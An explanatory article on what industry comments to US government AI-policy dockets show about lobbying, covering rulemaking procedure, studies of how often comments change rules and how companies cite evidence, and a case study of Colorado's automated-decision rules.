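# What industry submissions to government AI comment dockets reveal about lobbying strategies

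## What is a comment docket, and why do AI companies write to one?

A comment docket is the public file in which a US government agency collects its notices on one matter and the written comments on them. Anyone may file a comment, including chip makers, trade associations, universities and novelists. Most federal agencies keep their dockets on Regulations.gov, where anyone can read the notices and comments. Since 2023, agencies have used dockets to ask about copying books and images to train AI models, publishing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), securing AI agents, and selling advanced chips abroad.

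Dockets are useful for studying how the AI industry lobbies because most other lobbying leaves no text behind. A comment has a date, a named author and a specific request, which a reader can later compare with what the government did. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted 13,698 comments in 40 federal AI dockets that had led to some government response. About three quarters of those comments were shorter than two pages, and private individuals wrote most of the short ones. The researchers removed short filings, duplicates and unreadable files, which left 2,664 comments. Businesses wrote 709 of these, more than any other group.

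### From notice to final rule

Congress often passes a broad statute and leaves an agency to fill in the details by writing rules, which bind the public much as a statute does. Because the officials who write these rules are not elected, Congress requires them to consult the public first. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default procedure, and *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes its steps.

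The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The notice must cite the law that gives the agency its power and set out either the draft rule or its subject. The public can then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change the draft in response. It then publishes the final rule, explains the rule's basis and purpose, and responds to the comments. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later.

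Before an agency publishes a "significant" rule, in draft or final form, it also sends the text to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks the rule against the president's policy and gathers views from other agencies. The officials who read a company's comment are therefore often not the last people to change the text.

Agencies differ in how much they publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, lets a company file a confidential version of its comment if it also supplies a public one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and guidance, warned commenters in 2026 that it would post everything without redaction. Some comments never appear online, so Tran and colleagues had to file freedom of information requests to obtain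 146 of the comments they studied.

### What the agency owes in return

The text of the *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' copy, requires only "consideration of the relevant matter presented" and a "concise general statement" of the agency's reasons. Courts have built a stronger duty on those words. According to the 2021 edition of the Congressional Research Service's overview, the agency must respond to "significant" comments. Courts generally treat a comment as significant if the agency would have to change the rule should the comment prove correct. An agency can therefore lose in court for failing to answer one technical objection, even though it can pass over a thousand letters of general disapproval.

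The Supreme Court showed how much this can matter in *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had rejected the air-quality plans of more than 20 states and proposed a single binding federal plan for all of them. The Court found that the EPA had given no reasoned response to commenters' concerns about that plan, and so had probably not reasonably explained its rule. It blocked enforcement while the litigation continued. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the four dissenting justices objected that no one had raised this procedural argument. Both opinions give companies a reason to put every objection in the docket, early and in detail.

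This duty applies to rulemaking but not to a request for information (RFI), a notice in which an agency asks for views before it has drafted any rule. Other names for such notices include "notice of inquiry" and "request for comments," according to the *Regulatory Glossary* of the training firm Regulation Writers. An RFI need not lead to a rule, and the agency need not respond to the comments it receives. In a typical example, the *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST promised to consider and post every relevant comment. But it said only that responses "may inform" the work of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), such as testing AI systems and writing technical guidelines. A commenter whose advice CAISI ignores has no obvious grounds to sue.

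With an interim final rule, the agency issues a binding rule first and invites comments afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act permits agencies to skip prior comment when they find good cause, and it exempts military and foreign affairs functions altogether. Export controls have a broader exemption. *Administrative procedure* (2024), a section of the U.S. Code, excludes export control functions from both the Act's notice-and-comment provisions and its judicial review provisions, with two narrow exceptions. BIS cited this exemption as its reason for acting "without prior notice and comment" in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which prolonged the pause on an export rule from 2025.

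BIS often asks for comments anyway, but it doesn't have to, and it doesn't face the usual penalty for ignoring them. In the AI diffusion rule, for example, BIS (2025) set worldwide licensing conditions for advanced chips and placed controls on the weights of some closed models. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register. According to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), companies did not have to comply until 15 May, which was also the last day for comments. They therefore had four months to object to a rule that was already in effect.

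In November 2026, BIS restricted the supply of chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, without first taking comments. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applied from the day of publication and allowed comments for the next 60 days. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS (2026) disclosed in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Companies that comment may therefore be writing to an agency that does not draft the rule.

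Britain consults the public in much the same way, but its duty to answer comments is less strict than the American one. A department publishes proposals, invites written replies for some weeks and usually issues a response. Government guidance tells departments to publish that response within 12 weeks or explain the delay, but no general statute obliges them to answer each significant point. Courts do require departments that consult to do so while their proposals can still change, and to consider the replies conscientiously. This gives a disappointed company some grounds for a court challenge, though weaker grounds than it would have against an American agency that left an objection unanswered in a rulemaking.

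### The main AI dockets

Six US dockets contain most of the written argument over AI policy. Among the agencies in the table, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House science office. OSTP ran the consultation on the 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's programme for AI.

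| Agency and subject | Year | Type of notice | Comments | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office, AI and copyright | 2023 | Notice of inquiry | More than 10,000 | Three-part report, 2024–2025 |
| NTIA, open-weight models | 2024 | Request for comment | More than 300 | Report to the president, July 2024 |
| BIS, AI diffusion | 2025 | Interim final rule | 67 by 17 May 2025 | BIS dropped the rule in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026 |
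| OSTP, AI Action Plan | 2025 | Request for information | 10,068 | AI Action Plan, July 2025 |
| CAISI, security of AI agents | 2026 | Request for information | Period closed 9 March 2026 | Input to CAISI's guidelines and testing; no report promised |
| BIS, remote access to chips | 2026 | Interim final rule | Period open until 19 January 2027 | Rule in force since 19 November 2026 |

The counts measure different things. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research and collected the replies for OSTP, reports 10,068 responses on its *Comments Received* page, after removing duplicates and off-topic filings. The figure of 67 for the diffusion rule is a raw count from just after the period closed, and BIS may have posted more comments later. The difference in scale is still real. Copyright and the Action Plan concerned the livelihoods of writers and artists, thousands of whom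 filed comments, while export controls attract specialists. For example, the Federal Register record of BIS's October 2023 chip rule lists 41 comments.

Four of the six notices in the table are requests for views, and the agency could legally have ignored the responses. The other two are export rules that Congress exempted from the ordinary procedure. None is a proposed rule, so the strict duty to respond to comments that American dockets are known for barely applies to the main dockets on AI. Any influence companies have had through these dockets must come from something other than the threat of a lawsuit over unanswered comments.

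### How a comment differs from other lobbying

Companies have several other ways to press their case, and the law exposes each of them to the public to a different degree.

In a private meeting, a company's staff can speak frankly, suggest a compromise and see how an official reacts. No general federal law requires agencies to publish a record of such meetings during an ordinary rulemaking, though some do so under their own policies. OIRA is one of the more open offices. It logs its meetings with outsiders about rules under review and lists who attended, but not what they said.

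Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies and lobbying firms file quarterly reports that list the issues they worked on, the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and roughly how much they spent. They do not have to report their arguments. The Act also excludes written comments in a public proceeding from its definition of a lobbying contact, so filing one does not by itself make a company's engineer a lobbyist.

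Campaign money goes to politicians and groups that support them, not to agency staff. Federal law bars corporations from giving directly to candidates for Congress or the presidency, but they may run political action committees that their employees fund and give to groups that campaign independently. Public filings show who paid whom and how much, but not what, if anything, the donor wanted.

By contrast, the public can read the whole argument in a comment but can usually learn nothing about the conversations around it. Companies use the channels together. After the remote access rule came out, lawyers at Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advised affected firms to consider raising concerns with the agency directly, through trade associations or in the comment file. Tran and colleagues note that industry has an enormous advantage over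 other groups in the press, in lobbying and in testimony to Congress. A short comment from a large company is weak evidence that the company did not care about the outcome, because it may have made its case through another channel.

### Why put a position on paper

Given those private routes, a company needs some reason to publish its views where competitors and journalists will find them.

The traditional reason for writing to a docket is to build a record for court. A judge who reviews a rule looks mainly at the material the agency had before it, so an objection in the docket can help a challenger in a way that one made over lunch cannot. According to Cooley PubCo (2024), a law firm's blog on securities regulation, the US Chamber of Commerce persuaded a court to strike down a Securities and Exchange Commission rule on share buybacks, in part because the Commission had failed to respond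 to the challengers' comments. Tran and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Alexander Love, who argues that agencies also have lawsuits in mind, and acknowledge comments to build records that will survive in court while keeping their freedom to decide as they like.

Judging by the table, this motive explains less about comments on AI than about comments on most other subjects. Export rules mostly can't be challenged through the usual kind of lawsuit, and an RFI produces no rule to challenge. The motive can still apply indirectly, because an RFI can be the first stage of a later rulemaking, and a company that has already objected in writing can point back to its comment. In the copyright docket, several AI developers were also defending lawsuits over their training data, and the judges in those cases might read a report by the Copyright Office.

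The second motive is to supply the agency with material it can use. Officials who draft technical rules need numbers and definitions, and the companies they regulate often have the best ones. The remote access rule, for example, applies when a data centre gives covered customers more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capacity, and BIS adds together the capacity of data centres that operate as a linked whole. Morrison Foerster suggested that industry consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up. An operator that disliked the rule could make the large request that BIS withdraw it, or it could explain why a different threshold would catch the same Chinese users and spare ordinary customers, which an official could adopt by changing one line. Requests for information invite this kind of help directly, as when NIST asked for concrete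 examples, case studies and recommendations on agent security. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the danger here "information capture", meaning influence that comes from supplying the volume or technical detail of information on which a regulator depends.

The last motive is to reach readers outside the agency. Trade associations depend on members' dues, and they can show members a filed comment as work their dues paid for. A company can use a comment to tell investors which regulations it expects to be able to operate under. It also shows rivals its position, which makes it easier for them to support the same request or attack it. This is an inference from how companies behave, since few would describe their filings that way, but some of the behaviour is hard to explain otherwise. In March 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published their Action Plan submissions on their own websites,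 although sending them to OSTP would have been enough to reach the officials drafting the plan.

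## How often do public comments change a rule?

Agencies must consider comments on a draft rule but don't have to follow them, so evaluating a claim that AI companies shaped a rule through its docket requires knowing how often commenters succeed in ordinary cases. The best available figures come from rulemakings, and they are only a loose guide to the main AI dockets, most of which are requests for information (RFIs).

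### Counting 42 million comments

Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, assembled the largest collection so far, with 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. Earlier studies typically covered tens or hundreds of rules. The team built the dataset partly to test how well language models can imitate public comments, but researchers can also use it to compare what commenters asked for with what agencies did.

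The researchers used language models to break the text into small pieces. From each rule they extracted provisions, meaning single commands, permissions or prohibitions, such as a duty on employers to report something. They grouped near-identical comments, took one from each group, and extracted 13.6 million specific claims, along with about 94,700 passages in which agencies responded to comments. Search software then paired texts on similar subjects, a small model trained for the task scored the pairs, and a larger model made the final decision on the plausible ones. This let the team follow a claim from the comment to the draft provision it concerned, the agency's reply and the final text.

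Human annotators checked 50 labels from each of eleven steps and confirmed 95% of them. A harder test used the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 repeal of its net neutrality rules, in which the Commission unusually cited individual comments. An earlier researcher had used those citations to link comments to responses, and the software recovered 88% of the links.

The small matching model performed very poorly at six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Energy, where the team had 25 or fewer true matches to test it on. The researchers could extract usable text from about 71% of comments overall but only 43% at NIST. The Federal Communications Commission received 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments, so any figure that counts every comment equally mostly describes that agency.

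### What the agencies did

Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. For the remaining 29%, either the agency only acknowledged the comment or the software could not classify the reply.

Those percentages leave out comments that received no reply. Spangher and colleagues linked only about 18% of all comments to any agency response. If the agreement rates hold across that 18%, roughly 6% of all comments received even partial agreement. When identical letters are counted once, agencies answered between 27% and 87% of comments, depending on the agency. Under the same assumption, between 10% and 31% would have received at least partial agreement.

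An agency can agree with a comment in its reply without changing the rule, so the team also compared the draft and final texts in the 6,954 dockets that had both.

| What happened to the draft provision | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agency kept it as it was | 80,246 | 49% |
| Agency modified it | 12,466 | 8% |
| Agency dropped it | 70,279 | 43% |
| Total | 162,991 | 100% |

Agencies also added 71,857 provisions that had no counterpart in the draft. Some of these are probably reworded draft provisions, because a thorough rewrite could be counted as one deletion and one addition. Such counts also depend heavily on method. Andrew Leahey, whose extraction prompts the team reused, reported in a 2026 article that a third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule, whereas the table implies that 57% do.

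The researchers then measured uptake, the appearance of a commenter's wording or substance in the final text. Agencies took wording directly from 10.8% of the comments on provisions they modified and 26% of the comments on provisions they added. They addressed the substance of another 11.8% and 32%, respectively, in their own words. Human reviewers checked 51 of the model's direct-uptake labels without knowing its answers and upheld 80% of them, or 86% if close paraphrases count. If 80% of all the direct-uptake labels are correct, the direct figures would fall to about 9% and 21%, without adjusting for any cases the model missed.

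The 26% figure covers only comments that the software had already matched with a provision the agency went on to add, so it isn't a commenter's chance of rewriting a rule. The 10.8% figure covers only provisions that the agency chose to modify, which were 8% of draft provisions. If comments were spread evenly across all draft provisions, a comment would have less than a 1% chance, or about one in 120, of leaving its wording in a modified one. The true figure is probably higher, since people tend to write about contested provisions and agencies are more likely to revisit those. The calculation mainly shows how much the rate depends on which comments and provisions are counted.

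The uptake figures also omit deletions, which regulated companies often want. If a company persuades an agency to remove a reporting duty, that change adds no text to the final rule. Agencies dropped 43% of draft provisions, but the study doesn't estimate how many they dropped because a commenter asked. The published uptake rates could therefore be well below regulated companies' real rate of success.

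An agency's reply to an individual comment is a fairly good guide to what the agency did with it. When the agency agreed with a comment, the commenter's wording entered the rule 74% of the time, compared with 53% when it partly agreed and less than 3% when it disagreed.

### Do businesses do better than other commenters?

Researchers have disagreed about this for decades. According to a literature review by Tran and colleagues, early studies found little evidence that taking part in rulemaking gave industry disproportionate influence. Later work with more data suggested that it did. A 2006 article by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, and found that agencies appeared to alter final rules to suit business commenters but not other groups.

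Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 complicates that finding. When agencies cited a comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two thirds of the time. They often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. A trade association cited often in an agency's explanation of a rule may therefore have had its requests rejected.

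Love's two thirds is close to the 64% of replies in the DOCKET data in which the agency did not agree with the comment even in part. The match may be partly luck, because Love's figure measures changes in text and the DOCKET figure measures the agency's expressed opinion. Still, both suggest that an agency usually answers a comment without giving the commenter what it wanted.

These findings are compatible, because businesses could win more often than other groups while still losing most of the time. They could also win more often for reasons other than being businesses. Spangher and colleagues found that a comment's length, its topic and the agency that received it were important signals of uptake, and businesses differ from individual citizens on all three. Tran and colleagues add that computational studies of large comment collections have found at best weak associations between what commenters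 request and what final rules contain. Businesses probably have an advantage in some agencies and on some kinds of rule, but its size is unknown.

### Why a matching request doesn't prove influence

If a company asks for an exemption and the final rule contains it, the company's comment may not have caused the exemption. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has made this point about regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees. As Tran and colleagues summarise his argument, a rule that matches one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture.

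A rule change can match a comment's request without the comment having influenced it. The agency may have already intended to make the change. It may have put two options in its draft, so some commenters would appear to have won whichever it chose. The agency and the commenter may have taken the same idea from a statute, a court ruling or another state's law. Officials in another part of government may have insisted on the change during review, for reasons not recorded in the docket. Or a company with good lawyers may have correctly predicted what the agency would do and asked for it.

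Counting the changes made after comments can also understate industry's influence. An agency may have already written a mild first draft because it expected objections.

A reader can rule out many of the false matches by asking four things of any apparent success:

1. **Was the request specific?** "Avoid burdening innovation" fits almost any outcome, whereas "allow 45 days instead of ten" does not.
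2. **Was it absent from the draft?** If the agency had already proposed the idea, the comment may have supported it but did not introduce it.
3. **Does it appear in the final text?** A change in a speech or press release does not bind anyone.
4. **Does the agency credit the comment?** The DOCKET results suggest that an agency's stated agreement is informative, although Love's work is a reminder that agencies also discuss comments for legal protection.

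A request that meets all four conditions is good evidence of influence but not proof, because several groups often ask for the same thing and officials may have first heard it in a meeting. Failing the test is weaker evidence that a group had no influence, because agencies sometimes take advice without saying so, and a group that persuaded officials before they wrote the draft would fail the second condition.

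### Colorado's rules on automated decisions

Most federal AI dockets have no draft rule, so they offer few chances to apply this test, but Colorado offers one. In May 2026 the state replaced its unimplemented 2024 AI law with Senate Bill 26-189, which covers software that helps make important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A company that uses such software must tell the people affected, explain adverse decisions and, in some cases, offer human review. A companion law, the Chatbot Safety Act, requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages, disclose that users are talking to an AI and follow protocols on suicide and self-harm.

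The first law reaches only software that "materially influences" a decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the software's output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome. Much of the law's practical reach depends on how officials interpret that phrase. If a recruiter glances at a candidate's AI score and then makes up her own mind, her employer's duties depend on whether the score materially influenced her decision.

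Colorado's timetable makes it unusually easy to compare the rules before and after public comment. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, officials took informal comments until 13 July and filed draft rules on 11 August. They promised to consider comments received by 4 September when preparing a revised draft, and to post every comment online. The revised draft came out on 6 October, so readers can compare it with the September comments. A public hearing followed on 26 October, and the Attorney General adopted the rules on 19 November.

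The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, wrote one of the most detailed letters. *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026) goes through the August draft rule by rule, and seven of its requests are specific enough to track.

| Chamber's request in September | August draft | Later text | Does it meet the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define "materially influence" by a "substantial factor" standard | One of two options | October draft adopted it | No, the draft already contained it |
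| Set out signs that a person really reviewed the decision | Less developed, by the Chamber's account | October draft added grounds; the adopted rules include similar ones | Largely |
| Allow a grace period or promise lenient enforcement | Neither | A promise in the cover letter to the October draft | In part, since the promise isn't in the rule |
| Let companies disclose categories of data source | Companies must name each source | October draft still required names | No |
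| Allow 30 days to answer requests for more information | Ten business days | 15 days in the adopted rules | Barely |
| Let reviewers use AI tools during human review | Prohibited | Still prohibited in the adopted rules | No |
| Narrow the definition of "financial or lending service" | Did not cover debt collection, on the Chamber's reading | Adopted definition covers loan servicing and debt collection | No, officials went the other way |

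The "substantial factor" standard, which looks like the Chamber's biggest win, was one of two standards for "materially influence" that the state wrote for its August draft. Under Standard 1, almost any output with more than a trifling effect would count, while Standard 2 required the output to be a substantial factor in the decision. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's account from August, describes regulators asking the public to help choose between them. The Chamber asked for Standard 2, and the October draft adopted it, but one set of commenters would have seen its preference in the rule whichever standard regulators chose.

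Industry may have had its effect earlier. In July, before any draft existed, CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked officials to tighten the threshold. Officials had invited such letters to inform their drafting, according to the Colorado Attorney General's page. But CCIA pointed to California's much narrower test, which covers only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and Colorado did not adopt it. The July letters may have encouraged officials to offer a narrower option, but they probably did not supply its wording, because the phrase "substantial factor" was already in the 2024 Colorado law that the new statute replaced.

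The evidence is better on human review. In September the Chamber asked for objective signs that a person had kept real control, such as authority to look at other information and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation. New language in the October draft let companies rebut the presumption that software had influenced a decision by showing, for example, that someone had independently reviewed substantial information. In a second letter, dated 26 October, Crenshaw (2026) called this an improvement on earlier drafts. The new language is close to the Chamber's specific request, and the adopted rules contain a similar list of evidence. However, the claimed link between these changes and the September comments comes from the Chamber, which, as a trade association, has reason to show its members that its letters worked. Colorado's officials could also have taken the idea from California's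 regulations, which ask whether a human reviewer looked at other relevant information and had authority to change the decision.

The Chamber's request for a grace period or a statement of enforcement discretion got a response that was easy to trace but of limited use to business. The cover letter to the October draft said the Attorney General would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw objected that such a statement would not bind future enforcement decisions, and asked for at least twelve months or a written policy in the rule itself. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups made the same complaint at the October hearing. The law's start date remained 1 January 2027.

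The Chamber's arguments may have helped produce a rule it liked less. In September it told the state that an example in the draft, in which a bank used software to refer an overdue credit card account to collections, did not fit the draft's definition of a financial service, and it asked officials to delete the example. Officials could also remove the inconsistency by widening the definition, and the adopted rules expressly include loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Other commenters may have asked for that change, so the Chamber's letter is only a possible cause.

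The presumption of influence changed in a similar way. The October draft presumed that software had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed its output and the output was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw asked officials to strike the second part, because the presumption would cover a reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the software. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text, in which the presumption arises when software produces a score, rank or recommendation about a person and the company reviews it before or during the decision. A decision that departs from the software's output now counts as evidence for rebutting the presumption. The trigger Staney quotes no longer includes the words the Chamber disliked, but without them the presumption covers more decisions. A hiring manager who interviews every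 candidate and also sees their AI scores must still be able to document her own review.

A simple search for the Chamber's requests in the final text would count this last change as a success. The DOCKET method, which covers both wording and substance at a much larger scale, is somewhat less prone to that mistake because its model could label a comment "opposed". But a model given short extracts could easily miss how one deletion changes the effect of the whole rule.

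In October, the privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments calling the proposed rules a positive step but arguing that many provisions would still let companies avoid responsibility for harm. Their objections and the Chamber's are both consistent with the department having accepted drafting suggestions from business on how to rebut the presumption while refusing most of its requests to shrink the duties themselves.

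Business groups got the delay they sought at the hearing, at least temporarily, through a court challenge to the Colorado law by Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules.

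## What evidence do industry comments contain?

In a 2024 survey of 115 former EPA regulators by Rachel Topazian and colleagues, respondents valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. Tran and colleagues also found that company comments had fewer citations than comments of the same length from any other kind of organisation, although AI companies have more data and technical recommendations to offer than almost anyone else.

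### How the researchers counted citations

The team searched the Federal Register for eight terms, such as "large language model" and "frontier model", and narrowed the 208 results to 40 dockets from ten agencies. These dockets contained 13,698 comments. The team excluded 10,452 that were shorter than two pages and another 582 for other reasons, such as being mass-campaign letters, which left 2,664.

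A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted every sentence that carried a hyperlink, footnote or reference, along with its source. The researchers tested it against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. About 80% of the links and footnotes it extracted were correct, and it found a little over 80% of those the researchers had marked. Errors of that size could badly distort the count for one comment. They probably don't explain a two-to-one gap between groups, unless the model misread one group's formatting much more often than another's.

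The team sorted 26,540 citations into four types: 14,403 websites, 5,364 research articles, 5,095 government resources and 1,678 legal sources. Simple rules, such as checking for a .gov address, classified most of them, and a second language model looked up the rest. The researchers kept the model's high-confidence answers, and 620 of the 623 they checked by hand were correct.

Longer comments contain more citations, some organisations write to many dockets, and some notices invite more references than others. The team's regressions therefore control for length and give each organisation and each docket its own baseline. In effect, they compare a company and a university that write the same number of words in reply to the same notice. They do not adjust for an organisation's budget or for what it asks for in its comment. The regression on types of evidence covers 26 dockets, presumably because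 the other 14 had no comments left after filtering.

### What companies and other groups cite

The main regression implies about four citations in a company comment of typical length. The table compares the other groups' citation counts at the same length, with companies set to 1.

| Commenter type | All citations | Websites | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
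| Company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trade association | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| University | 2.4 | 1.5* | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Government body | 2.2 | 1.6* | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

\* The difference from companies could be chance.

Companies mostly cite websites in their comments. For every 100 websites, the regression estimates about 32 government resources, 17 research articles and 6 legal sources. The number of websites is a weak measure of evidence quality, because the category covers everything from blog posts to technical reports, and the researchers could classify two thirds of the websites only as "other". AI companies often publish serious technical work on their own sites.

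Civil society comments cite much the same mix of sources as company comments, but contain more than twice as many citations. Applying the table's multiples to the company mix puts websites at about 65% of citations for both groups. University comments rely more on research articles, which make up about 40% of their citations by the same calculation.

Trade associations cite legal sources at more than three times the rate companies do and government resources at more than twice the rate, but they cite research about as often. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which firms write informally and their associations argue from statutes and agency documents. The citation rates are consistent with that account, but they don't show that anyone arranged it. Associations exist largely to deal with government and employ people who know the law, so they would probably cite more legal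 sources even if they never discussed their letters with members.

Trade associations typically represent companies, so comparing only companies with civil society groups leaves out some of industry's best-documented filings. Civil society groups cite about 1.4 times as many sources as trade associations, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Who cites their own work

Tran and colleagues also counted self-citations, meaning citations to a website or paper that the commenter's own organisation produced. Of the 779 commenters they examined, 55.8% cited themselves at least once. The top 5%, or 38 organisations, accounted for 54.8% of all 3,817 self-citations. They were 13 civil society groups, ten companies, nine universities and six trade associations. About half of company comments contained a self-citation, a share that was not reliably different from other groups'.

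When companies cite their own research, they are more likely than civil society groups or universities to cite preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Of the 117 company self-citations the team found, 75 (64.1%) were to preprints, compared with 48.6% for civil society groups and 38.5% for universities. The numbers are small, and the team presents the pattern as something for others to follow up. Preprints are also common in AI research. They made up 41.9% of all research citations in the comments, and 43.5% of the preprints cited later appeared in peer-reviewed venues. An official can reasonably ask who has checked a company's preprint, but a finding isn't wrong just because it appears in one.

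Companies' own work made up 15.6% of the research they cited, about the same share as for government bodies and civil society groups, but universities' own work made up 40.3% of theirs. The researchers' own figures therefore contradict the statement in their discussion that businesses refer to their own research most often.

### What a citation count misses

Much of what a company knows has no published source. A cloud provider might tell BIS, from its customer records, that a proposed chip threshold would catch hundreds of hospitals and banks. That could be the most useful sentence in the docket, but it would add nothing to a count of citations. Neither would a chip maker's sales figures or an engineer's account of how a safeguard fails in practice. Such claims are still evidence, though a weakness is that officials have to take them largely on the firm's authority.

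Under the counting rules, the extraction model also ignored documents that a commenter named without a link, footnote or reference, so a company could discuss NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for a page without adding to its total. The team set aside every attachment after the first. Only 165 submissions had more than one attachment, and many of the extras were duplicates, but others were research papers.

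A count also treats a careful citation and a misleading one as equal. Studies of other industries have assessed the quality of the evidence. *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products* (Hemmerich, Klein and Berman, 2017) examined comments on flavoured e-cigarettes and found that opponents of regulation were more likely to rely on sources that lacked peer review and had conflicts of interest. *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy* (Lauber, McGee and Gilmore, 2021) checked food-industry submissions to the World Health Organization (WHO) claim by claim. Only six of 114 factual claims rested on research that was both independent and peer-reviewed, and all six misrepresented it to some degree. In one, a soft-drinks association cited a study of the sugary drinks tax in Berkeley, California, as evidence that people had consumed more calories. The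 association left out the study's sales data, which showed people buying fewer sugary drinks and more water. Nobody has yet checked a large set of AI comments this way.

The two-page minimum removed 10,452 comments. Individuals wrote 8,327 of them, and the other 2,125, for which the team had no record of commenter type, averaged 184 words. The filter suits a study of citations, since a single paragraph rarely contains any, but it means that the figure for individuals covers only the minority who wrote at length. Most members of the public probably cite even less. The filter also excludes any company that sends one page endorsing its trade association's letter, and any engineer who corrects a number in a draft in three sentences. Without knowing who wrote the 2,125 unclassified comments, one can't tell whether including them would widen or narrow the gap between companies and other organisations.

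### Do the results count against information capture?

*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how information capture could happen even to honest and determined officials. No rule limits how much a commenter may file, and companies benefit from filing a great deal of technical detail because they can threaten to sue over unanswered objections. Their opponents must pay people to read it, and the poorer groups gradually drop out. Officials are left with a one-sided record and lawsuit threats from the companies alone, and they give way on at least some points. Wagner thinks this can happen even if the companies aren't trying to overwhelm anyone.

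Companies wrote 27% of the AI comments the team studied and cited less research than any other kind of organisation except trade associations, which cited it at about the same rate. This doesn't fit the simplest form of the theory, which implies that companies will flood the docket with technical material. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) found that industry supplied about 81% of the comments on the EPA's air toxics standards and public interest groups about 4%. The 27% and 81% aren't strictly comparable, because the AI figure excludes trade associations.

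Tran and colleagues have good reason to claim only that comments *alone* offer little support for information capture. Their regressions hold length constant, so they measure how densely commenters cite, whereas Wagner is mainly worried about volume. An 80-page comment and a five-page one would look the same if their citations were proportional to their length.

Most AI dockets also lack the legal incentive central to Wagner's account, so the modest company filings of the past few years may be a poor guide to what companies would file if an agency proposed a binding AI rule that they could challenge in court.

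Information can also reach officials outside the docket. In the air toxics study, industry averaged 84 informal contacts with the EPA per rule before the agency published a proposal, compared with 0.7 for public interest groups. If AI companies have similar access, officials may already have the technical material by the time a comment arrives, so it would be unsurprising if the comment contained little of it. The citation data are evidence against companies flooding officials with information through the docket, but they can't rule out flooding through meetings and calls.

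### Is "evidence-based policy" a delay tactic?

Tran and colleagues argue that the comments' sparse citations conflict with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking", which they describe as a potential delay tactic. They take the idea from Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, who point out that tobacco and fossil fuel interests also called for more evidence when they wanted to delay regulation. Their main worry is that if governments wait for strong evidence before requiring companies to disclose anything, they may never get it, because the companies hold much of it.

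The food industry offers a precedent. *Non-communicable disease governance in the era of the sustainable development goals*, a study of the industry's arguments in WHO consultations, reports that respondents widely pledged support for evidence-based policy and often cited a lack of evidence as grounds for delay. Lauber and colleagues later found that the industry's submissions gave no specific source for 43 of their 114 factual claims.

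The citation counts can't establish the same thing for AI. The team did not record which companies called for evidence-based policy, so the companies making that demand may not be the ones that cite little. A company that says there is no evidence of some harm also has nothing obvious to cite, and it is fair to expect the agency proposing a rule to show that the problem exists. The charge is stronger against a company that makes confident claims without sources, for example that a rule will drive developers abroad.

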